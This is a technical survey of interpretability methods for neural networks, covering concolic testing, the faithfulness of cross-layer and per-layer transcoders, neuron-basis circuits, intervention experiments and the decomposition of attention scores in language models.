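Some uses of learned patterns don't need a proof. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used them as shortcuts in a larger MNIST network. If an image fit a pattern in an early layer, they returned the predicted digit and skipped the remaining layers. With patterns that were at least 98 percent accurate on separate images, this cut running time by 22 percent and lowered accuracy from 99.43 to 99.03 percent.

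The 2025 paper also applies Prophecy to CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images with captions. The researchers used CLIP to distinguish cars from trucks and collected 400 images it classified correctly and 97 it misclassified. They recorded 263,168 values per image from the 18th layer. From these values, the decision tree produced a rule with six conditions for correct answers and a rule with three conditions for errors.

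The rule for correct answers had 100 percent precision and 92.3 percent recall on the training images, but its precision fell to 67 percent on the test images. The published percentages fit a test set with 100 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, or 67.1 percent correct. On such a set, a rule that always predicted "correct" would have had about the same precision.

The rule for errors had a precision of 36.4 percent, little better than chance, since about 33 percent of the images were errors. The test results give little support to the claim by Gopinath and colleagues that these rules "show potential". With 263,168 values to choose from and only a few hundred images, a decision tree can easily find conditions that fit the training images by coincidence. The researchers report no solver proof for either rule.

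### Transformers and the softmax problem

In *Concolic Testing on Inference Decision Logic of Neural Network Models*, Hong, Yu and colleagues rewrote the attention layer in basic Python so that a concolic tool could follow every calculation except the exponentials in softmax. The tool replaces the arguments of those exponentials with their concrete values. The paper works through a small example that can also show how far the resulting formula generalizes.

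The input has two positions. The first holds a symbolic number v, which is 2 in the concrete run, and the second holds 1. At the first position, one part of the head's output is a weighted average of v + 1 and 2. In the concrete run the weights are 0.998 and 0.002, so the tool records the formula 0.998v + 1.002. The real weights change with v:

| v | Recorded formula | True output |
|---|---|---|
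| 2 | 2.998 | 2.998 |
| 1.25 | 2.250 | 2.192 |
| 0 | 1.002 | 1.893 |

The code does contain branches, because it first subtracts the highest score in each row to keep the exponentials from becoming too large, and finding that score requires comparisons. Here the recorded comparisons amount to v > 1, the condition for the first position to have the highest score in both rows. For v between 1 and 3, the formula is off by less than 0.06. At v = 0, where the second position has the highest score, the error is 0.89.

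The path condition thus excludes the worst error in the table, but the formula is still not exact because the condition shows only which position is ahead, not by how much. An attribution graph freezes the same weights without recording these comparisons, so it gives no warning even when a different position is ahead.

The tool looks for changes to one or two pixels that alter a model's label. It tries the branches with the most influential neurons first. It estimates influence with SHAP, which measures how the output changes when a neuron's value is replaced with values from other inputs. Like DART, the tool checks every candidate with a real run, so it reports no false label changes.

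One transformer, with one attention layer and 8,747 parameters, was trained to recognize items of clothing. By altering one pixel, the tool changed the model's label for 67 of 100 images. With two pixels, it succeeded on 6 of 31 images. The one-pixel test had failed on 33 images, so the two-pixel test probably used mainly those harder cases. In a model with two attention layers and 103,795 parameters, the tool succeeded on 8 of 29 images with one pixel. A simpler search that took branches in order of discovery succeeded on 11 but needed far more solver calls.

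In a larger study, Hong and colleagues tested three compact transformers and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They allowed one input value to change and limited the search to 15 minutes per image. Their tool changed the label in 60 percent of 500 cases, compared with 15 percent for a search method that did not use the model's internal structure.

These results give the number of successful changes but don't show whether different images fail for the same reason. The earlier experiments provide some evidence on this, though from a small convolutional network for MNIST rather than a transformer. The tool found 39 cases in which changing up to eight pixels changed the label. In each case, the researchers marked up to 20 percent of the neurons in every layer as critical, based on their influence. Of the network's 4,430 neurons, 245 were critical in more than half of the cases.

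If the critical neurons were independent from case to case, we would expect fewer than one to reach that level, so the overlap is not due to chance. It may occur because MNIST digits are centered, and neurons that take input from the middle of the image therefore matter for almost all of them. Counting the critical neurons for unaltered images would help show whether the 245 neurons have anything to do with the errors.

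### How far exact methods scale

Proofs become difficult even in networks with a few hundred units. The ACAS Xu network has 300, and checking one of its safety properties directly took 31 minutes. Gopinath and colleagues reduced this to 7 minutes by splitting the proof in two. They first proved that a pattern fixing 48 of the fifth layer's 50 units guarantees the right advice, and then that every input in the region of interest produces this pattern.

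Another property covered a larger region, and the direct check had not finished after 12 hours. The researchers proved the property by dividing the region according to known paths and checking the parts in parallel. The longest of these checks took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

Searching for a single bad input scales to larger networks because most of the input can stay fixed. The CIFAR-10 study included ResNet18, a convolutional network with about 11 million parameters in its standard form. But such a search finds an input that changes the label and does not describe the region where the original explanation holds. Even with one or two symbolic pixels, the conditions from the final layers of the small transformers for clothing images could exceed a gigabyte.

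Current language models have billions of parameters, and none of these studies proves anything about a model of that size. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders doesn't make the problem small enough. The largest transcoder for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model has 10 million gates per token, more than 30,000 times as many as the entire ACAS Xu network.

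## Toy models whose mechanism is known in advance

A concolic tool records what the program itself does, while an attribution graph traces a transcoder that imitates the model's MLPs. A transcoder can match an MLP's outputs while computing them differently, just as two programs can sort a list correctly with different algorithms. Nobody knows the full mechanism of a real language model, so researchers have looked for such mismatches in small networks whose mechanism they chose themselves.

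### A transcoder that skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a network that the researchers built by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

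g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, exactly one of e and f is 1; otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The sum therefore reaches 2, and i equals 1, only if both XORs are true. This happens for four of the 16 possible inputs.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each detect one of the input combinations that make the final result true, and write that result directly, along with the intermediate values. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the matching intermediate values.

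The transcoder is thus a lookup table, and a graph built from it would connect the inputs directly to i. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same data learned the real second step, with second-layer features that read only e, f, g and h, as neuron i does.

### Why training can reward the shortcut

The sparsity penalty for a feature depends on the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. The tanh in the penalty widens the gap, because a strongly active feature incurs about the same penalty however many layers it writes to. The training loss doesn't reward the transcoder for preserving the order of steps, so training favors a shortcut if it reconstructs the outputs equally well with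 a lower penalty.

The toy model doesn't prove that the penalty caused its shortcut. Five features that copied the five neurons would have three active on each of the four true inputs, one on each of the eight inputs with a single true XOR, and none on the rest. That averages 1.25 active features per input, compared with about two in the trained transcoder. If the transcoder could add a constant to its outputs, this faithful solution would have been sparser than the shortcut, so something else about the training may have caused the shortcut.

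A cross-layer transcoder is also meant to merge repeated steps, but Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where it may merge too much. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduces to features in layer 1. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction, so it is unfaithful if the interaction also occurs in the original model.

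One proposed remedy is to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to four layers incurs four times the penalty of writing to one. Someone who tried this on Qwen 3 models reported that the active features were spread over the layers about as unevenly as before. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training.

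### Signs of shortcuts in language models

If cross-layer transcoders move computation into early features, early layers should have unusually many active features. The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer version, the number of active features was similar across layers.

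They also built graphs of Gemma 2 2B for a few dozen prompts and summed the positive edges into the most likely next token. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of this contribution came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it grew steadily with depth. Both results fit the theory, but a feature that merely persists through many layers would also count toward the early ones. The Gemma transcoders also came from different teams, so their training may explain part of the difference.

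The two kinds can even lead to different conclusions about what the model has learned. Gemma 2 2B has memorized the MIT license, a short text that accompanies much open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it predicts "sell" with nearly 100 percent probability.

In the per-layer graph, this prediction comes mainly from two groups of features. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other activates in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. The model appears to use general grammar, with memorization adding the specific word. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features. Most of its paths lead back to features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are active almost everywhere, which suggests pure memorization.

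The two accounts imply different behavior on other prompts. If the per-layer account is right, part of the mechanism should also operate in texts unrelated to licenses. The verb-list features were active at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts with verb lists and in none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" in the MIT license and also shifted the predictions from the present tense to participles in an invented license.

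These tests support the per-layer account, although nearly half of the new prompts did not activate the features. The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer account could still be correct in this case, since nobody knows the model's true mechanism.

### Are correct predictions enough?

When the researchers published these results online, one reader asked whether the toy transcoder also gives wrong outputs on new inputs, such as numbers other than 1 and −1. The reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Lange, one of the researchers, welcomed the proposed test but replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than correct outputs. Two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school.

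A shortcut written by hand, simpler than the one the transcoder learned, shows how much depends on the test. It adds up four units, one for each choice of signs:

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

| Inputs a, b, c, d | Original network | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8, −0.8, 1, −1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, with e to h erased | 0 | 1 |

The shortcut agrees with the original on every input between −1 and 1, including fractions absent from the 16 training inputs, but not at a = 2. The two also disagree on a training input if an experimenter erases the first layer's results before the second layer uses them. The original then computes i = ReLU(−1) = 0, while the shortcut still returns 1 because it doesn't use those results.

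The reader's criterion is enough for someone who only wants to predict outputs. But researchers also use attribution graphs to decide which internal step to change, and a shortcut can mislead them about that even on the prompt it came from.

Another reader pointed out that one MLP layer can compute the whole toy function and asked whether it matters which circuit we see. Lange answered that a transcoder is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and that this model used two steps. The same reader thought the license case might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. Lange argued that the loss encourages such omissions, but said the team was working on more cases to support this.

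Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

On varied data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these units. Olah then changed the data so that 5 percent of it was a single input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder added a feature that recognizes this input and produces all three outputs at once. One active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three, so training favors memorizing the input even though the original layer doesn't treat it specially.

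Suppose the memorizing feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), writes its activation to all three outputs, and is the only active feature. On the repeated input, it correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If x₂ falls to 0.9, the correct outputs are 1, 0.9, 1, but the feature gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. A graph of the repeated input would show each output depending on all three inputs, which would be wrong for even the smallest change to the input.

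Olah found that the memorizing feature disappears if training also penalizes differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. He presents the work as very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where neurons that represent several features at once blur the Jacobian.

### From toy models to a known mechanism in GPT-2

The XOR network refutes the general claim that perfect reconstruction on every training input guarantees the right mechanism. It can't show how often transcoders in large models take shortcuts, and its small size makes a lookup table unusually easy to build. With k pairs of inputs instead of two, the step-by-step network needs 2k + 1 neurons, while a table with one feature per true combination needs 2ᵏ features. For ten pairs, that is 21 neurons against 1,024 features, which a transcoder with millions of features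 could hold. For 30 pairs, the table would need more than a billion features.

Researchers can make toy models more realistic by compiling a known program into a transformer and then training a more ordinary transformer to do the same computation. This is hard to do reliably. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports 30 attempts, of which 21 produced a transformer that failed to reproduce its program's behavior on new inputs. Another program did not compile in time, leaving eight usable cases. The programs that pass such a check may be simpler than average.

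Researchers can also use a real model on a task that has already been partly reverse-engineered. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number greater than 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that promote years after a cutoff and suppress years before it, where the cutoff depends on the starting year. Dunefsky and colleagues later studied the same task with per-layer transcoders.

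Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies a cross-layer transcoder to the task. The researchers built one graph, for 1711, selected its most influential features, and measured what those features did for about 100 starting years. These are five of them:

| Feature | Starting years for which it contributes | Ending years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Most years | Above 12, and especially above 60 |
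| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even numbers |

The first feature promotes years above a threshold that barely changes with the starting year. On the original prompt, the threshold is just above 11, so the feature appears to compare numbers, but it also promotes 62 after a start in 1790. The second and third features depend on the starting year, but they cover such narrow ranges that other prompts presumably involve other features. The graph for 1711 therefore contains features relevant to the task, but not a single rule for all years.

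This could mean that the transcoder divides a general mechanism into special cases, but the comparison is imperfect because Hanna and colleagues selected neurons using many prompts, while Goodfire selected features using one. The heatmaps behind the table also measure only each feature's direct effect. In ordinary text, several of these features appear to respond to a wider range of numbers than the table suggests.

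### Graphs built from the model's own neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace graphs through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B instead of using transcoders. On four subject-verb agreement tasks, they selected neurons using one set of sentences and tested them on another. When they left about 200 neurons intact and set the rest to their average activations, the model kept nearly all its preference for the correct verb form. These circuits were about as small as the best ones made of learned features.

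The result conflicts with the earlier finding by Ameisen and colleagues that neurons perform substantially worse than transcoders. But Ameisen and colleagues set weakly active neurons to zero in that comparison and, as Arora and colleagues note, did not test the same tracing method on the full set of neurons.

Neuron graphs use the model's own neurons, so they need no error terms and cannot invent a feature that the model lacks or introduce a substitute mechanism. They still hold attention weights and normalization denominators constant, and they also freeze part of each neuron. Llama's neurons multiply an input x by the smooth factor 1 / (1 + e^−x), and the graph keeps the value of that factor from the original run. This causes the same error as freezing the weight in the toy attention head at the start, because the formulas are identical. Neuron graphs therefore have more concretized values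 in place of the transcoder's sharp gates.

Neurons can still reveal intermediate steps. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with clear meanings. These formed groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin, among others, similar to those Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

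Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, study what a neuron adds to the residual stream. The usual objection to neurons is that each one responds to unrelated things, but in the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An explanation of what this neuron adds applies to both prompts, even though an explanation of what activates it on one is of little use for the other.

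Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning if they move it to most other layers. Facts remain spread across neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts.

How readable a neuron graph is also depends on how many neurons matter. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Arora and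 colleagues already consider their circuits too large for a person to interpret easily, and they suggest grouping neurons and describing the groups automatically.

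## Interventions on real models at a single prompt

Real language models have no hand-built mechanism to check a graph against, so researchers change something inside the model and see whether the rest of it responds as the graph predicts. A concolic tool makes a similar check when it runs the input its solver returned. The tool changes the program's input, while most of these experiments keep the prompt and change an internal value.

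### Changing a feature in the original model

The original model has no transcoder features, so a researcher has to convert a change in a feature into a change in the MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the feature's activation by a chosen factor, such as 0 to erase the feature or −1 to reverse it, and calculate how this changes the feature's contribution to the MLP outputs in a range of layers. They hold the MLP outputs in that range at the changed values and let the original model compute the MLP outputs in later layers. The attention patterns keep their recorded values throughout.

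Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one set of paths for the last digit of the answer and another for its approximate size. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit paths and left the others mostly intact, as the graph predicted. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. The graph did not predict what the new last digit would be.

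In these experiments, the researchers choose the layers and the strength of the intervention, and both choices make success more likely. For the acronym "DAG", they picked the range of layers in which suppressing a group of features had the largest effect on the answer. Reversing the one feature that promotes an A in the second position had little effect, but multiplying its activation by −5 had a visible one. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such large factors because their features capture only part of each mechanism. A successful test at −5 supports the direction of an effect but provides little evidence about whether the graph has its size right.

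### Influence scores against measured effects

In a more systematic test, Ameisen and colleagues erased each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. They compared each change with the graph's influence score for that pair of features, which adds up all the paths between them. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72, so the graphs predicted fairly well which effects would be larger than others.

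A rank correlation does not test the predicted sizes, since it would be the same if every prediction were ten times too large. Influence scores also ignore signs, so the researchers compared them with the absolute value of each change. The test therefore could not detect cases where the graph shows one feature exciting another that it actually suppresses.

On the same number of prompts, they measured how much erasing each feature changed the model's output probabilities. Influence scores predicted the size of the change better than direct edges to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation alone. The longer paths in the graph therefore contain real information about the model.

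Those longer paths are the part worth testing, because the direct edges are almost certain to pass. In the acronym example, which uses invented numbers, the "Analytics" feature contributed 1.8 of the target's input of 2.2. With attention fixed, this contribution reaches the target through the same weights in the model as in the graph, so erasing the feature lowers the target's input to 0.4 in both. Ameisen and colleagues note that this result is guaranteed if the altered range of layers ends at the layer where the target reads its input.

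Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. If a researcher suppresses A, B falls automatically. Whether C also falls and the word becomes less likely depends on how the original MLPs respond, and the graph could be wrong about that.

### Perturbing the whole frozen model

Another experiment tests the local replacement model as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change at one token position in the local replacement model and in the original model. They changed an earlier feature, added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or added a random vector. For each model, they subtracted the undisturbed run's activations from the disturbed run's at each later layer. They then compared the change in the replacement model, which served as the prediction, with the change in the original.

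One layer after the disturbance, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the squared error is relative to the squared length of the real change, the two measures are connected. With c for the cosine similarity and r for the predicted length divided by the real length:

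normalized squared error = 1 + r² − 2rc

For c = 0.8 and r = 1, the error is 0.4. The reported averages therefore fit a prediction of about the right length that points about 37 degrees away from the real change, or one at the same angle that is 40 percent too short. Predicting no change would give an error of 1, so the local replacement model is much better than that but far from exact, even one layer later.

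The errors grow over the following layers, gradually in direction, while those in length can become very large. Larger transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs better, but their errors in length were worse and their errors in direction seemed slightly worse. Per-layer transcoders gave similar results for direction. Their squared error was lower at first, but in the largest versions it then grew slightly faster.

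The researchers suspect that the constant denominators cause much of the error in length. These denominators cause the most error when a disturbance is strong, and researchers often need strong interventions to change a model's answer. Suppose the residual stream has a root mean square of 10 and a disturbance adds a perpendicular vector of the same size. The true denominator rises to √200, or about 14.1, so the frozen model's normalized vector is 41 percent too long. If the disturbance is a tenth as large, the vector is only 0.5 percent too long.

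These figures exclude any error from freezing attention, because the researchers also froze the attention patterns in the original model. In the hash example, this would be like replacing hash(y) with 567 in both the program and the tool's record. The two would then agree on the first test for every y, so the tester would never see the divergence. The measured errors come from the transcoder, its constant error terms and the denominators. In ordinary use, changing a feature can also change the attention patterns, and these experiments don't test the prediction that this causes errors even for small changes.

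### Coverage is a different measure

Researchers often compare transcoders by how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through no error node. It is stricter than the completeness score, which gives partial credit. On one prompt from a patent document, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. The completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78.

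*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. Its own design, a cross-layer transcoder whose layers share a fixed budget of active features, scored highest. With 360 active features per token, it beat a per-layer design by 0.04 on replacement and 0.008 on completeness.

These scores measure how much the features account for, not whether the features respond to changes as the model does. The cross-layer transcoder in the XOR example reconstructed everything perfectly, so its graph needs no error nodes and would get perfect scores, even though the transcoder skipped a step of the real computation.

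*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also distinguishes reconstruction from replacement, and argues that a disturbance should have the same effect in a replacement model as in the original. It compares transcoders with substitutes made from the MLPs' own most active neurons plus small trained corrections. The transcoders' reconstruction error was between those of two neuron-based versions, but replacing the MLPs with transcoders changed the model's output probabilities substantially more than replacing them with any of the neuron-based versions.

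### Why a head attended where it did

To explain why an attention head read from a position, Kamath and colleagues split its attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Each pair has one feature at the reading position (the query side) and one at the position being read (the key side). The features come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary models that reconstruct the residual stream from a small number of active features.

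An explanation of a score is useful only if the head matters for the answer. The researchers therefore also calculate how much of each edge every head carries. For a source feature s, a target feature t and a head h:

contribution of h = a_s · a_t · (v_s · W_OV,h · v_t) · weight_h

Here a_s and a_t are the two activations, v_s and v_t are the features' directions, and weight_h is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. For example, if the activations are 2 and 1, a head with a fixed factor of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.9 contributes 0.9, and a head with a factor of 0.1 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.1. The first head then accounts for 90 percent of the part of the edge that runs through attention, so an analyst would look at its score first.

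This calculation is simple only between neighboring layers. If two features are ten layers apart in a model with 12 heads per layer, information can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the 12 heads at each layer, which makes 13¹⁰ routes, or about 138 billion, without counting the different positions each could visit. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing features at every layer, so that no edge passes through more than one head in a row. They also tried two designs that put features on the attention layers instead, but these accumulated more reconstruction error, and error nodes dominated the results.

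### "Aunt Sally"

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continued with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the answer. It therefore attributes the prediction to the word's earlier appearance, but doesn't explain why the model chose that word over any other in the text.

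Kamath and colleagues traced those edges to a small set of heads and examined their scores. At the second "Aunt", the heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The feature for an aunt's or uncle's name is active on "Sally" because other heads have already moved information there from the first "Aunt". Those heads match a first name with a title just before it, such as "Aunt" or "Mr."

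To test this, the researchers selected the 3 to 10 percent of heads that carried most of the edge. They suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally" only where these heads used it to compute attention scores, so the information available for copying stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. An ordinary attribution graph cannot predict this result, because the whole effect passes through attention patterns, which the graph holds constant.

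The experiment also gives a rough idea of what freezing attention can hide. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not steering, they had to steer fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They think that when some heads stop reading from "Sally", heads in later layers start reading from it and partly make up for the loss. In this case, a test with frozen attention would exaggerate how much the model depends on the steered heads.

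The explanation does not cover every factor that might matter in a similar text. If the text mentioned several people with titles, the model should probably use the most recent one, but the researchers had not yet studied the role of position. An attention score can also have several independent causes. For a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends in "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Features for "Mary" match features for the word after "Mary", and separately, the aunt-or-uncle features on both sides match each other. Removing one match would leave the other, so an analyst who knew about only one could wrongly expect its removal to stop the head from attending.

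### Multiple choice and yes-or-no questions

The frozen graph for the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II did not show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads reading from option B respond to a "correct answer" feature on the key side. The bias on the query side gives these heads a constant tendency to attend to correct answers, and features that indicate a multiple-choice question strengthen this tendency.

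The researchers then suppressed the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to option A or C, which changed the model's answer. That feature seems to combine features for 1945 with features for the end of the war, but its origin is less clear because error nodes obscured the connections between the words.

Kamath and colleagues asked a model whether a banana is yellow, then strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one, but only in the inputs to the query side of the concordance and discordance heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even though the prompt still contained the word "yellow". Scaling the output of a single head from either set could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" required a stronger intervention than the opposite change, perhaps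 because several checks have to succeed before the model answers "Yes".

The same heads helped the model check that 18 + 5 = 23. They compared the 5 with a feature for numbers that are 5 apart, and the researchers found no clear sign that the model first computed the sum. So a mechanism found on a question about fruit also operated on arithmetic, although different features controlled it.

### From a score to a condition on the pattern

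Even a complete explanation of the score at "Sally" doesn't fully explain the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores at other positions. If the score at "Sally" is 3 and the only other position has a score of 0, "Sally" gets a weight of 0.95. If the other score is 5, the weight is 0.12, although the match between "Aunt" and "Sally" is the same.

The condition for a position j to receive at least 90 percent of the attention is:

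Σ_k≠j e^(score(k) − score(j)) ≤ 1/9

The sum includes every other position that the head can read from. If all the other scores are equal, j needs a lead of about 4.4 in a 10-token prompt and about 6.8 in a 100-token prompt. A lead that is large enough in a short prompt may therefore be too small after someone adds irrelevant text. An analyst could expand each score in this condition into pairs of features to get the kind of symbolic condition that a concolic tool records. But that condition would involve the features at every position, including many that played no visible part in the original run.

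Competition also makes interventions harder to interpret. Suppose two positions hold the same information, each with a value of 1 and a score of 3, and a third position has a value and score of 0. The weights are 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024, so the output is 0.976, and a frozen graph attributes half of it to each of the first two positions. If a researcher prevents the head from reading the first position, the weight on the second rises to 0.953 and the output falls by only 2 percent. This makes the first position look unimportant, even though blocking both reduces the output to 0.

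*GIM* (2025) calls this effect attention self-repair and argues that it undermines common tests of whether an explanation is faithful. To reduce the problem, the method changes how gradients pass through softmax and freezes normalization, which can also compensate for a removed component. When an intervention has little effect, the graph may therefore describe the original run correctly but fail to predict what happens without that component.

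*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for examining single attention heads and reports that explanations of individual attention scores can suggest too broad a rule. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the model splits into 1 and 776. In each example the researchers examined, the score came from a match between a feature for the 1 and a feature for the other three digits. This seemed to apply to every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the explanations of the scores had shown this limit.

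The researchers also returned to the head that selects multiple-choice answers. There, the score depends on a match between "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question" and "correct answer". But none of the texts that activated the head most strongly were multiple-choice questions. In a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, entirely different features produced the match. In all these cases, the head found content the model had marked as relevant and copied it. Luger and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a single general behavior. If so, the original explanation was correct for its prompt but much narrower than the mechanism.

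Another head shows that a conclusion can carry over to other inputs even when its numbers change. This head tends to connect places that do not belong together. It was tested on 185 sentences, each of which listed five cities as belonging to one country when one of them was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended with a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" where an earlier head had placed information about Zambia.

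Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight to 0.08, as the explanation predicts. When the researchers tried the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27, less than a third of the original 0.87. The explanation correctly predicts that other countries attract more attention to the "a" than Zambia does, but freezing the weight at 0.87 would usually give a large error.

To get a more compact description of what heads match, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, divide the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. A score is high when the query and key align within one of these parts. This gives an analyst fewer terms to examine than separate pairs of features would.

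*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) comes closer to symbolic conditions by expressing a head's computation as a weighted set of rules. Each rule makes an output feature more or less likely when one feature is followed later in the text by another. These rules can apply to texts the model has not been run on, but they approximate the head, so they lack the guarantee of a sound path condition. One 2026 method, described in the next section, tests the attention pattern more directly by removing signals until an attention weight falls below a threshold.

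### Replacing attention with sparse units

Transcoders made MLPs easier to trace by replacing them, and researchers have tried to do the same for attention. An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an early attempt to train a replacement for a whole attention layer. The researchers then did narrower studies of separate questions.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces a design called Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention. It replaces a layer's heads with a much larger number of small units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit has an attention pattern and reads a single number from each position:

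activation(i) = Σ_j weight(i, j) · (x_j · v)

Here v is the direction the unit reads. The unit multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Like a transcoder feature, it always writes in the same direction, so a person can try to label it. An ordinary head can write in many directions, so a single label is less likely to fit.

Transcoders for the MLPs and Lorsa for attention give every layer a sparse substitute. The 2025 paper built a replacement for a two-layer transformer from these substitutes and used it to trace how the transformer repeats earlier sequences, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. The graph included the reasons for the attention scores. The original transformer was too limited to show more interesting behavior.

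OpenMOSS calls the combination a complete replacement model. According to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page, the group released the trained parts for that model in April 2026. The attention nodes in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* are Lorsa units. Neuronpedia's examples include the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

"Complete" describes which types of layer the model replaces, not how accurately it replaces them. A sparse attention unit can produce the right output by reading from the wrong positions, much as the XOR transcoder produced the right output without the intermediate step. Its attention weights still come from softmax, so a graph built with these units explains the weights in one run but does not turn them into inequalities.

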